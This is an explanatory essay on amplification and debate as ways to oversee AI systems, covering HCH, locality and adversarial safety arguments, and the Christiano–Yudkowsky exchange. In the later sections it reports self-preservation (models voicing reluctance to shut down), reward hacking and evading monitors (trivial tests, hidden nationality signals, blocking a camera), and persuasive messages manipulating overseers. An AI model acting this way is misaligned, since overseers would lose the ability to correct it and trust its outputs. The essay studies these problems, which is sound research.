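# Locality and Adversarial Checking as Sources of Safety in Amplification and Debate

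## What are amplification and debate?

Amplification and debate are two proposals for training AI systems on questions whose answers their human supervisors cannot check unaided. Researchers at OpenAI published a paper on each in 2018. Both use the system being trained to help the person supervising it. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the model, and combines the answers. In debate, two copies of the model argue against each other, and a person decides which one won.

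### The shared problem

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, meaning a score, label or model answer that separates good outputs from bad ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where this signal can come from. A program can supply it for the game of Go, because the rules settle who won, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. Neither source works for setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these jobs, or take in enough of the situation to judge someone else's attempt. Waiting for the results eventually produces a signal, but the paper puts the delay at ten years per data point for the design of a public transit system.

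The usual workaround is to use a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to correlate with what people want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system that optimizes satisfaction ratings hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ones. A supervisor's opinion of an answer is also a proxy. If the supervisor cannot tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, training rewards both equally.

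Researchers now call this the problem of scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) frames it as whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system whose reasoning it cannot reproduce. Geoffrey Irving, who devised debate and is now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely partly on some version of scalable oversight. He added that none of the methods people are applying definitely works at scale. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab running such a protocol in production.

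### Amplification

The procedure of Christiano and colleagues needs one person and one model, and it runs as a loop.

1. The person receives a question and, instead of answering it outright, writes a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of the model answers the subquestion. The person reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
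4. The model trains on the original question paired with the person's final answer, until it can produce answers of that quality directly.
5. The loop starts again, with the improved model as the helper.

In amplification, the person splits the question and combines the answers with help from copies of the model. Distillation then trains a faster model to reproduce what the person and the copies produced together. A decomposition is a way of splitting a question into subquestions whose answers settle it. A worker is a human or model call that handles one subquestion within some limit on time or input.

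At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns to copy those simple answers. With its help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones, and the model learns those answers in turn. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Nguyen (2020) explains that amplification raises a system's ability from X to X + a, and distillation then lowers it to X + a − d because the faster model is an imperfect copy. The system improves only while a is greater than d. This can happen even if copies of the model work together inefficiently. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy alone, the model still has something better than itself to learn from.

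To reduce the human time needed, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate the person's part, which was to choose subquestions and combine answers. They tested the system on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model saw a fixed reshuffling of 64 items and had to work out where a given item would land after many repetitions. A question about 32 repetitions can be split by asking where the item lands after 16, and then where an item starting there lands after 16 more. On all five puzzles the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls for help with decomposition, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program played the person's part in these tests, so they show that the loop can be stable when good decompositions exist, not whether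 people can find decompositions for messier questions.

The tree of subquestions exists only during training. The finished model answers in one go, and Christiano and colleagues expect it to often work quite differently from the tree, using shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole.

### HCH, the idealised tree

If the loop ran forever and distillation lost nothing, the result would be HCH, which Paul Christiano described in January 2016 and reposted under the title *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). The name is a recursive acronym of that title. In the description, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on.

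A reader of the post asked how such a regress ever produces an answer. It never does if every Hugh passes his question on unchanged. Another reader suggested that each Hugh answer the question himself if he can, and otherwise pass down only smaller pieces of it. The pieces eventually become easy to answer, and the answers are passed back up. Without a rule like this, the definition does not pick out a single system, as paulfchristiano conceded in the same discussion.

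One commenter proposed a finite version of this tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day to think and can send ten questions to the level below, for a total of about 1.1 billion person-days. Christiano guessed that a tree this size could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, though he acknowledged that most people were less optimistic. The commenter objected that one day is too short to become fluent in calculus.

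HCH is a target that real training can only approach. Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, illustrates the gap with chess. An unlimited tree of humans could play perfectly by assigning every possible continuation to somebody, but a trained model that has to answer quickly could not, because there is no known way to compress all that work into one call.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game instead of a division of labour. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The judge might be told, for example, to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.

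Each debater trains to maximise its own chance of winning. The game is zero-sum because exactly one debater wins, so anything that raises Alice's chance lowers Bob's by the same amount. The two therefore gain nothing by helping each other mislead the judge. Training uses self-play, the method behind the strongest Go and chess programs. One model plays both sides, so as its attacks improve, it practises defending against stronger ones. As in amplification, a second model can learn to predict the human's verdicts and judge most of the training games. After training, users can take the opening answer without running the debate.

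Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side sees nothing it could say to change the judge's mind, and resigns. Alice may not switch from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, because that would concede that Bali had beaten her first answer.

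The judge therefore hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers only if a debater thinks they will decide the matter. All the possible points and counterpoints about the holiday form an enormous tree, and a debate follows one path through it. The hope is that a path chosen by two strong opponents is good evidence about the whole tree, much as a weak Go player can learn which of two professionals is better by counting the score at the end of one game.

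The rules of debate don't limit how long a debater thinks, how much it knows or how it is built. Irving and colleagues wanted this freedom so that a safe method could compete with unsafe ones.

### Choosing one city out of 64

The same holiday question shows how differently the two schemes divide the work. Suppose a traveller wants the best destination out of 64 cities. After reading about any two cities, she can reliably tell which she prefers, and her preferences never form a cycle, but she cannot compare all 64 at once.

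For amplification, the cities are numbered from 1 to 64. The top worker receives the question "Which of cities 1 to 64 is best?" and asks one worker for the best of 1 to 32 and another for the best of 33 to 64. Those workers split their ranges in the same way. At the bottom of the tree, 32 workers each read about two cities and send the better one up. The workers at each level above compare the two winners they receive and send up the better one. This takes 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63 comparisons in six levels. Every worker reads about only two cities, and even the top worker never sees the other 62. The questions sent down the tree contain only ranges of numbers.

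Distillation then trains the model to replace the tree one level at a time. The model first learns to compare two cities by copying the traveller. She can then find the best of four by asking the model for the better city in each pair and comparing the two winners herself. The model learns to do this in a single call, which lets her handle eight cities, then 16. After six rounds, the model can pick one city from all 64 in a single call that replaces 63 comparisons, although the traveller has never made more than one comparison per question.

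In a debate, Alice names Lisbon, Bob names Kyoto, and the traveller judges which city is better. Alice loses if Bob can name a city the traveller prefers, so Alice's only safe opening is the best of the 64. The traveller therefore makes one comparison instead of 63.

The debaters now make the other comparisons themselves. Alice has to search all 64 cities for one that Bob cannot beat, and Bob has to search them for one that beats hers. The judge sees none of this. With 128 cities, the amplification tree would need a seventh level, while the debate would still take two statements and one verdict, although each debater would have twice as much to search. If the traveller misjudges a pair at first sight, as with Bali and the passport, the debate needs a few more statements. Irving and colleagues count the shallowness of debate as an advantage.

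The locality argument for amplification is that an amplified system is safe because every worker in it is too limited in time, input or aims to do harm that the overseer would miss. A version of this argument appears in Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's research. The adversarial argument for debate is that a debater's answers are safe to rely on because an equally capable opponent is rewarded for exposing their flaws.

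These two arguments rest on a difference in what the AI systems are trying to do, which Christiano and colleagues called the largest conceptual difference between the schemes. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion and has no stake in the answer to the main question. For example, the worker who compares cities 5 and 6 does not need to know that anyone is planning a holiday. In debate, the system that answers the subquestions is also defending an answer to the main question, and everything it says is meant to support that answer.

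### How debate came out of amplification

Amplification is the older idea. Christiano and Amodei, two of its three authors, also wrote the debate paper with Irving. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalled that he arrived at debate by thinking about amplification and discussing it with Christiano. He worried that splitting every question into pieces would waste so much effort that unsafe methods would outcompete amplification. He had also been considering a model that explains answers to people, then a second model that explains the explanations, but he could see no end to the series.

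Irving got the idea for a solution from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which had become very strong by searching a tree of moves during training and learning from the results. He realised that if the explaining model looked for flaws in answers, and the next model looked for flaws in those criticisms, the endless series would become a zero-sum game, which machine learning had just proved good at playing. In the interview he described amplification and debate as working on much the same tree. A person decides how to break up the question in amplification, whereas in debate the opponent picks the one subquestion most likely to show that the answer is wrong.

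## Why would limits on each worker make the whole safe?

People who make the locality argument have used a limited worker to mean one that thinks only briefly, reads only a little, or has no motive to do harm, often without distinguishing these meanings. Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019) collects misunderstandings about iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). One reader wrote in a comment that they had gone back and forth on why the scheme should avoid catastrophe. The reason might be that training starts by imitating people, who are safe. It might be that corrigible systems, those disposed to be honest with the people in charge, follow their instructions and help them correct mistakes, tend to become more corrigible. Or researchers might need separate techniques to rule out the worst behaviour. The reader recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of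 amplification, had taken imitation to be the reason, while Christiano had pointed to the separate techniques.

The choice of limit matters because each one blocks a different harm. A worker with only one day to think can still read a message in the first minute that turns him against the project. Restricting him to reading ten words at a time doesn't stop him from doing damage if he wanted to from the start.

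### Short thinking

*Paul’s research agenda FAQ* applies a time limit to the system that starts the loop. Its hypothetical example is a question-answering program that has learned everything on Wikipedia and can combine that information to answer new questions. The developers limit how long it spends on each question. They then train it to be corrigible, trusting that it is too weak to do anything dangerous without the overseer recognising the danger.

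Limits on each worker could plausibly make the whole safe because hiding harm takes work. A worker who wanted to sabotage a project would have to think of a plan, check that it would succeed and disguise it. An overseer can also follow an hour of reasoning more easily than a year of it. But the limits apply only to the starting system, and the loop is meant to produce systems far more capable than that one.

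Discussions of HCH often give each person one day, partly for a practical reason. Yudkowsky understood from his talks with Christiano that the reason was the amount of work needed to collect training data. A model learns from many examples of people's work, and no project could collect enough if each took a month. A thousand one-day examples take about four years of one person's working time, while a thousand one-month examples take 83. So the one-day figure isn't evidence that anyone has worked out how long a person, let alone a model, can safely think.

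### Small inputs

Christiano's case for small inputs starts from two ways a well-meaning worker can go wrong. One is bad luck. He imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Adding more copies of him helps, because several copies are unlikely to have the urge on the same day. The other is what he called an attack, a message that reliably makes its reader stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Extra copies don't help against an attack, because copies who read the same message will all stop cooperating.

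His remedy was to split each question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. To say what "simple" means, he imagined asking a well-intentioned person to pick a question at random by any method they liked. Let µ(Q) be the probability that they come up with question Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

The measure is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A question that would turn up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and rarer questions have more.

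Some questions are too simple to split further. Christiano hoped that even the simplest attack on one person is more complex than these questions. If so, a group can take a question complex enough to hide an attack and split it into pieces that are each too simple to contain one. An attacker would then need a more complex attack to corrupt the group than to corrupt any member. A group made of such groups would be even harder to attack, and after enough rounds of grouping, no one could feasibly find an attack that works.

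This works only if splitting a question really does produce simpler ones. Christiano's reasoning depends on a detail of the random procedure: half the time, the person draws some larger question and then picks one of the N subquestions that come up in answering it. A subquestion Q′ can therefore arise from every larger question that leads to it, so

µ(Q′) ≥ [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] / 2N,

where Q₁, Q₂ and so on are those larger questions. Suppose the question actually under discussion makes up no more than 1/2N of the sum in brackets. Then Q′ is at least as probable as that question, and so no more complex. With 16 subquestions, 1/2N is 1/32, or 2 to the power −5. Somebody who sees only the subquestion must have no better than a one-in-32 chance of guessing what it was for, which means that each subquestion has to discard about five bits of information about the original.

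Christiano's example is the subquestion "When did this event happen?" Someone might ask it to learn whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, whether it resulted from the Spanish flu, or many other things, so it reveals little about the original question. A subquestion that repeats most of the original would discard almost no information and could pass an attack down the tree unchanged. Christiano was sure his definition was not the right one and expected to find a better one.

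Christiano also guessed how many questions a careful person could face before meeting an attack. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random questions (about 27 bits) would contain none and unsafe assuming the same of 10^30 (about 100 bits), but he didn't know where between them the trouble would start. The lower figure could at least be tested. Ten people who each produce a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about two million a year, so 100 million would take them 50 years. Christiano thought that a little deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, which would shorten the work to between three weeks and five years. His figures are intuitions and don't come from such a search.

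A worker who sees so little can still help to process a long text, because workers can pass parts of it along without reading them. Christiano considered an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under his scheme, one worker would know only that a sentence consists of certain words in a certain order, and other workers would each look at one word. Together they could work out what the sentence means without any of them reading the phrase. To trigger the failure, an attacker would have to get the workers to produce the phrase themselves.

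A misleading argument is harder to break into parts than a phrase, because at some point someone has to judge whether the argument is sound. Christiano hoped that workers could check each inference separately and then check whether the chain of inferences should have convinced them. But he could not rule out an argument that is convincing, whose convincingness also looks justified on inspection, and so on at every level. He later added that this way of processing text could not provide security on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

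### No reward for results

The remaining version of the argument concerns what training encourages a worker to aim at. Yudkowsky illustrated the worry with a program for solving Rubik's Cubes, which developers can easily score on speed and reliability. A program that also makes the computer's memory emit mobile-phone signals gets the same score, because the score measures only how well it solves cubes. Training on that score therefore produces a program that solves cubes, but doesn't ensure that it does nothing else.

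A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because it would have that person's properties and no others. Yudkowsky doubted that amplification could work, but he thought perfect imitation was the most interesting idea in it. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the problem, but he thought it was unachievable, and his approach did not depend on it.

In practice, distillation combines imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. Dai writes that people commonly mistake distillation for pure imitation, when Christiano and others working on amplification usually have reinforcement learning in mind. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, imitation mainly gives the new model a starting point. Most of the assurance comes from reinforcement learning, in which the amplified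 system helps set the reward and questions the model about its reasoning.

Workers may do more than imitate people, but training gives them no incentive to set up distant outcomes, because the overseer rewards them for actions it approves of on seeing them, whatever happens later. Training does give them an incentive to make their answers look good.

### The argument in four premises

Whichever limit its defenders have in mind, the locality argument needs the same four premises:

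1. Each worker is safe within its limit on time, input or aims.
2. A trained model keeps to that limit as a person would.
3. Combining safe workers adds no new danger.
4. People can split useful tasks finely enough for every worker to stay within the limit.

Safety depends on the first three. The third is doubtful because well-meaning workers can jointly carry out a plan that none of them understands. Without the fourth, the system might be harmless but of little use, and workers do perform some tasks worse, such as translating a sentence, when none of them sees the whole.

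Amplification's own defenders give the least support to the claim that a trained model keeps to the limit. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* states that distillation produces general reinforcement-learning agents whose thinking has none of the constraints of HCH. In the example of the 64 cities, the traveller's limit of two cities per question does not restrict how much the trained model works out before it names the best city.

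Yudkowsky pointed out that a person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but still cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, a model that could pass for a particular person all day would need that person's abilities in addition to its own. So a system that imitates a limited worker may be far more capable than the role requires.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* replies that the amplified team, which is still stronger than the model it trains, audits the model's reasoning thoroughly at random intervals. It punishes any subversion severely, so the model learns not to risk it. This may work, but the protection then comes from the audit, and the limits on each worker help only by keeping the team trustworthy. The audit also requires a way to get an understandable and honest account of the model's thinking, which the FAQ lists as a major open problem.

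### How much the overseer reads

William Saunders, a researcher who studied amplification, noticed that people were using the same name for two different schemes. In what he called high-bandwidth oversight, the person at each point in the tree has between 15 minutes and a day and reads as much as they can in that time. The main requirement is that they are trying to help. In low-bandwidth oversight, the person may see only inputs from a fixed, finite set and passes everything else along unopened. Saunders calculated that Christiano's two guesses for the size of this set, 10^8 and 10^30, correspond to inputs of roughly 10 and 38 words of ordinary English, or 6 and 24 pixels of a coarse greyscale image.

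High-bandwidth oversight is more plausible as a way to get work done. It draws on people's common sense, and researchers can try it now. But each additional worker adds another chance that somebody reads something corrupting, and one corrupted worker can corrupt the rest. Low-bandwidth oversight addresses this risk but greatly restricts what the scheme can do. When the possible inputs are finite, researchers could write down in advance how a person would respond to each one and replace the person with a table. The scheme can therefore do only what a very large number of table look-ups can do, and it loses the tacit knowledge that people apply when they see a whole problem.

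Saunders warned against mixing the high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth versions when judging whether amplification will work. The high-bandwidth version seems achievable, but it was the low-bandwidth version that Christiano was confident would be secure. Someone who credits a single scheme with both advantages will be too optimistic. Working this out made Saunders more nervous about the approach. A tighter limit on input makes it easier to believe that each worker is safe, but harder to believe that useful tasks can be split that finely.

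He also described three ways to picture the person inside HCH:

- **A hired worker.** Bob takes a job on an online marketplace. He reads a question of reasonable length, thinks for a short time, and either answers or writes subquestions for others like him. The case for safety is that Bob means well, reasons as people do and communicates in language that others can monitor.
- **A lookup table.** Alice leads a team of safety researchers who write down 100 million questions and decide what to do with each: which subquestions to ask, and how to combine the answers. The case for safety rests on the team's knowledge, proofs and tests.
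- **A manual.** Alice's team writes instructions for splitting questions safely, and Bob studies and applies them. He stands in for a table too big to write out, as a trained translator stands in for a list of every possible ten-word sentence.

Saunders thought that hiring a worker like Bob was not enough to make a safety case. He found it hard to trust that, without the design work Alice's team does, the system could keep growing and never hand control, deliberately or by accident, to an unsafe process. Bob can work short hours and mean well without knowing which ways of splitting a question are dangerous.

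Dai objected that the table and the manual give up much of what had attracted people to amplification. They had hoped that a system which learned to reason from people would cope with problems its designers hadn't foreseen, but a table requires the designers to foresee them. Saunders partly agreed, but replied that a person with a manual can still notice a typing error and answer sensibly, and that a team could add many redundant checks to a table. He conceded that people who see very little can correct only a few kinds of mistake. This is a problem for the locality argument, because its better-supported versions get much of their safety from careful design by experts.

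### Does longer thinking make models behave worse?

Reasoning models offer some evidence on whether workers that think only briefly are safe. These are language models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Experimenters can vary the length of this chain, which they measure in tokens (words or fragments of words).

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave several models the same questions with different reasoning budgets. In a typical question from the set about being switched off, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which chooses whether or not it is okay with that. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71–72%. On most of the other safety questions,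 the results were flat or noisy for every model.

With no reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to dismiss the idea that it wished to survive. With up to 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop but wondered whether the reluctance was real. The shutdown was hypothetical, so these answers don't show that a model would resist an actual one. They also favour short thinking less than the decline suggests, because even at the shortest length Claude Sonnet 4 failed to give the accepting answer 40% of the time.

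The same experiments showed that longer reasoning can make models get easy questions wrong. Gema and colleagues added irrelevant statistics to questions such as how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. When DeepSeek R1 chose its own reasoning length, its accuracy with five distractions fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. The team designed these questions to expose the problem, which did not appear on standard arithmetic tests.

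*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates a model's consistent errors from those that vary between attempts at the same question. Varying errors make up a larger share of the total when a question takes longer reasoning, though part of this pattern may come from difficulty, because models reason for longer on harder questions. A larger share of varying errors is relatively good news for amplification, since several workers can outvote a random slip, such as the one-in-a-million urge in Christiano's example. He considered an error that every copy makes the hard case.

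Other experiments test whether models comply with harmful requests. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that, on 2,000 such requests, turning reasoning on raised the share of harmful answers from Qwen3 models of every size tested, with the largest increase in the largest model. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that, for three sizes of DeepSeek-R1, attacks from one collection succeeded steadily less often as the limit on reasoning fell from 1,024 tokens to none. Attacks from a second, more adaptive collection kept working until almost no reasoning was left. So depending on the attack, cutting a model's reasoning by 90% or more may do little to reduce the attack's success.

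*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports the largest gap. It trained two small models on examples of reasoning and then gave them harmful requests. The smaller model's responses were harmful 41.7% of the time when it reasoned first and 1.9% when it didn't. For the larger model, the rates were 39.2% and 4.2%. The experiment didn't control when the models reasoned, so the requests that prompted reasoning may have differed from the rest. Two-thirds of the harmful chains of reasoning mentioned safety or ethics before going ahead with the request.

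But even there, length was not the whole cause. After a further round of training designed to keep the smaller model safe, it reasoned more often, before every answer, yet the share of its answers that were harmful when it reasoned fell from 42% to 10%. After the same training, the larger model reasoned much less often, but was about as harmful as before when it did.

More thinking can also help a model to recognise harm. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports experiments in which a model had to piece together a harmful purpose scattered across a long text. When the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b was raised in two steps, its share of safe responses rose from 7% to 60% and then to 76%, and its failures to identify the harm fell from 72.7% to 13%. This raises a concern about workers that think only briefly, because an amplification tree scatters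 information by design. A worker with little time may not notice that the innocent-looking pieces in front of it fit together into something harmful.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) treats the overall effect of longer thinking as unsettled. It cites earlier work on poorly aligned models that recognised harmful prompts and stayed inclined to refuse through most of their reasoning, until that inclination dropped sharply just before the answer. Limiting the length of reasoning is a crude defence against that kind of failure.

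The experiments support the claim that shorter reasoning makes some models less likely to comply with some harmful requests, but they do not identify a length at which a model becomes safe in general. They also measure whether models openly comply with harmful requests, not whether a worker with little time can hide a harmful plan from its overseer. The locality argument depends most on the claim that it cannot.

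### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about aims more directly in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They studied reward hacking, which is earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. They focused on hacks that take several steps, where an early action matters only because it sets up a later one.

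In a task with two steps, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the first step on the sum of both rewards. A model can therefore learn to take an odd first step because it raises the second reward. MONA trains the first step only on its own reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the second one. The model can still learn steps that serve a long plan, as long as the overseer can see why they help. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a model trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, although it keeps an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of the current step.

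Experiments compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. Under MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests that the experimenters had held back.

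In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then approved or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The experimenters had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an identical English applicant's with suspicion. The MONA model didn't, and changing the nationality on the form left its decisions about as good as before.

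In the last setting, a program pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid while a camera watches. It is meant to push in one box, but it can collect twice the reward by blocking the camera first and then pushing in two. The program blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs after ordinary training and in none after MONA, when it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. These rates come from *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which took them from data the original team had released.

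These results show that training can prevent a particular kind of planning by limiting what it rewards, even when the overseer cannot detect the plan. They provide little evidence about the effects of short thinking or small inputs, because MONA doesn't restrict how long the model thinks within a step or how much it reads. The settings are also small, and the experimenters built each one around a hack they already knew about.

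The protection depends a lot on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The smuggling came back, because the summary now earned approval by steering that copy. The same would presumably happen in amplification if developers rewarded workers for whether the tree's final answer turned out well. An imperfect overseer brings a different difficulty. Heath replaced the grid's ideal approval signal with one learned from examples and saw no camera-blocking, but in the best run the program did as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiments, so it had probably learned too little to do much of anything, good or bad.

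MONA also cannot stop a hack that fits inside one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each expected test and prints the right answer without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep each step smaller, by a safe margin, than the smallest one in which the model could do unacceptable harm. They expect this may be a severe restriction for a model far more capable than people, but they don't know how severe. Developers would first have to find out what such a model can do in a single step, and the locality argument depends on the assumption that it can do nothing dangerous.

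## Can safe workers add up to an unsafe system?

Even if every worker in an amplification tree is safe and every trained model keeps to its limits, the locality argument still assumes that combining the workers adds no new danger. The best-known attack on this assumption is Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), published with Christiano's replies after each point. Both accepted that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole, but they disagreed about what else a designer would have to ensure and how hard that would be.

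### Running a program that nobody understands

When Yudkowsky asked Christiano what a large tree of workers would look like in practice, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass one another the phone numbers of other workers, with nobody seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and the people outside receive fluent replies. Searle argued that since the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system doesn't either. Yudkowsky thinks the system can understand Chinese even though the man can't. But then, if the room orders dinner in Chinese, the man's taste in food doesn't affect the order.

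Yudkowsky thinks the same problem applies to good intentions. A person's good intentions guide only the choices that person understands. If a large group works out something that no member understands, no member can object to it.

His clearest case is a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that reads one symbol at a time from a long tape and looks up in a table what to write and which way to move. With enough tape and time, it can run any program. Suppose moral people operate its parts, and one of them must write 0 whenever he sees a 1 and the machine is in state 14. He does the same thing whether the machine is designing a vaccine or a poison. Letting him break the rule when his conscience demands it doesn't help, because he can't tell when the machine is doing harm.

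Nobody would build an amplification tree this way on purpose, but Yudkowsky's other example shows how one might end up like this anyway. He imagined workers who start the day knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and then stop for good. How could a system of such workers invent Hessian-free optimisation? This method trains neural networks using information about how the slope of the error changes, without computing the full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian.

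One worker could explain second derivatives to the next by comparing them to acceleration. Yudkowsky knew of no comparison that would explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for an engineer to use it, and he thought someone ignorant of calculus would be very unlikely to invent one. So either the tree never discovers the method, or its workers discover it by operating parts of a program that understands calculus, though they themselves do not. In the second case, no worker can tell whether the program is using the method for good or harm.

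Christiano had compared amplification to AlphaGo. Yudkowsky answered that the rules of Go give AlphaGo an outside standard, while a tree of workers has only the workers' own opinion of how well it is doing. Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people, even with little time each, to eventually converge on good enough answers.

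### Christiano's reply

Christiano's main reply was that he had never argued that a system made of aligned parts is aligned. He wrote that "unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens" and attributed it to specific optimisation pressures. Optimisation means searching through many possibilities and keeping whatever scores best by some measure, as a sales team does when it keeps the pitch that sells most. A system becomes dangerous when such a search favours something harmful.

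His plan was therefore to start with weak workers that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. This plan replaces the original premise with a narrower one, that combining safe workers adds no danger as long as the combination doesn't itself search for something harmful. Yudkowsky had asked for an assumption of this sort.

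The narrower premise is more plausible, but somebody has to make sure it holds. Christiano conceded that aligned workers can still carry out unaligned optimisation, "and then we're back to square one". Yudkowsky gave an example in which a very large tree runs a search for outputs that its workers approve of. He expected a search much more capable than the workers to find outputs that manipulate them into approving.

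A commenter later accused Christiano of claiming to have removed all pressure towards misalignment. He answered that removing it was the goal, and he listed possible sources. People may deliberately use powerful methods to keep up with competitors without knowing how to align them. Ideas may spread among the workers because they are good at spreading. The person the workers imitate may sometimes start pursuing harmful ends, by chance or in particular situations. Christiano believed there were plausible ways to deal with each.

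Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether people can divide hard thinking into pieces that they still understand. A reader in the same discussion called workers who contribute to reasoning they cannot follow "human transistors". This reader found it plausible that large teams of scientists with a week each could safely reproduce any intellectual progress that people can make, because a week leaves time to learn what the others have found. But the reader doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist's week without becoming transistors. If that is right, shortening the time limit makes each worker easier to trust but also makes it more likely that the workers are carrying out reasoning none of them understands.

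Christiano answered that workers can divide knowledge as well as labour. One worker might represent one condition that a theory has to satisfy and another worker a second, and neither needs to hold the whole theory. Another comment defending amplification predicted that demonstrations would show, within about one to two years, that people could split up tasks such as designing Hessian-free optimisation without acting as simple components like transistors. Two years later a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared, and suggested that they had not. The reply described progress on easier questions as reasonable but much slower than hoped.

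### Messages that are good at spreading

Elsewhere, Christiano named two ways a group of corrigible workers could become incorrigible as a group. One is that, as messages pass through the group, the patterns that spread well survive. In a large enough group, these patterns might come to pursue goals of their own.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who is sceptical of HCH, described how safe workers could form an unsafe system. A worker far down the tree ignores the question and instead returns a message arguing that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the argument is persuasive, the worker above passes the message on, whether or not the argument is correct. A very large tree produces many such messages, and each worker who receives several has to choose which to pass on. The message that reaches the top may be extremely good at persuading people, even though every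 worker meant well.

A rough calculation shows how strong this selection could be. In a ten-level tree where each person sends ten questions down, a billion workers sit at the bottom. Suppose one in a million of them returns a stray plea, which makes 1,000 pleas. Each has to persuade nine people in turn, ending with the person at the top. If 999 of the pleas each persuade one reader in ten, the chance that any of them gets through is about one in a million. If the remaining plea persuades nine readers in ten, it gets through 39% of the time. So a plea that reaches the top is almost certainly the persuasive one, although nobody in the tree was looking for it. In HCH the readers are all copies of one person, so a plea that persuades one of them will probably persuade the rest, and its chance of getting through could be higher than 39%.

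A rule that workers must discard anything that doesn't answer their question would stop the crudest pleas, but not a proper answer that contains a persuasive mistake. Christiano thought his remedies for individual workers (extra copies and simpler questions) would probably work for whole groups too. He added that he found the problem complicated and confusing, and that the tools for analysing it were missing.

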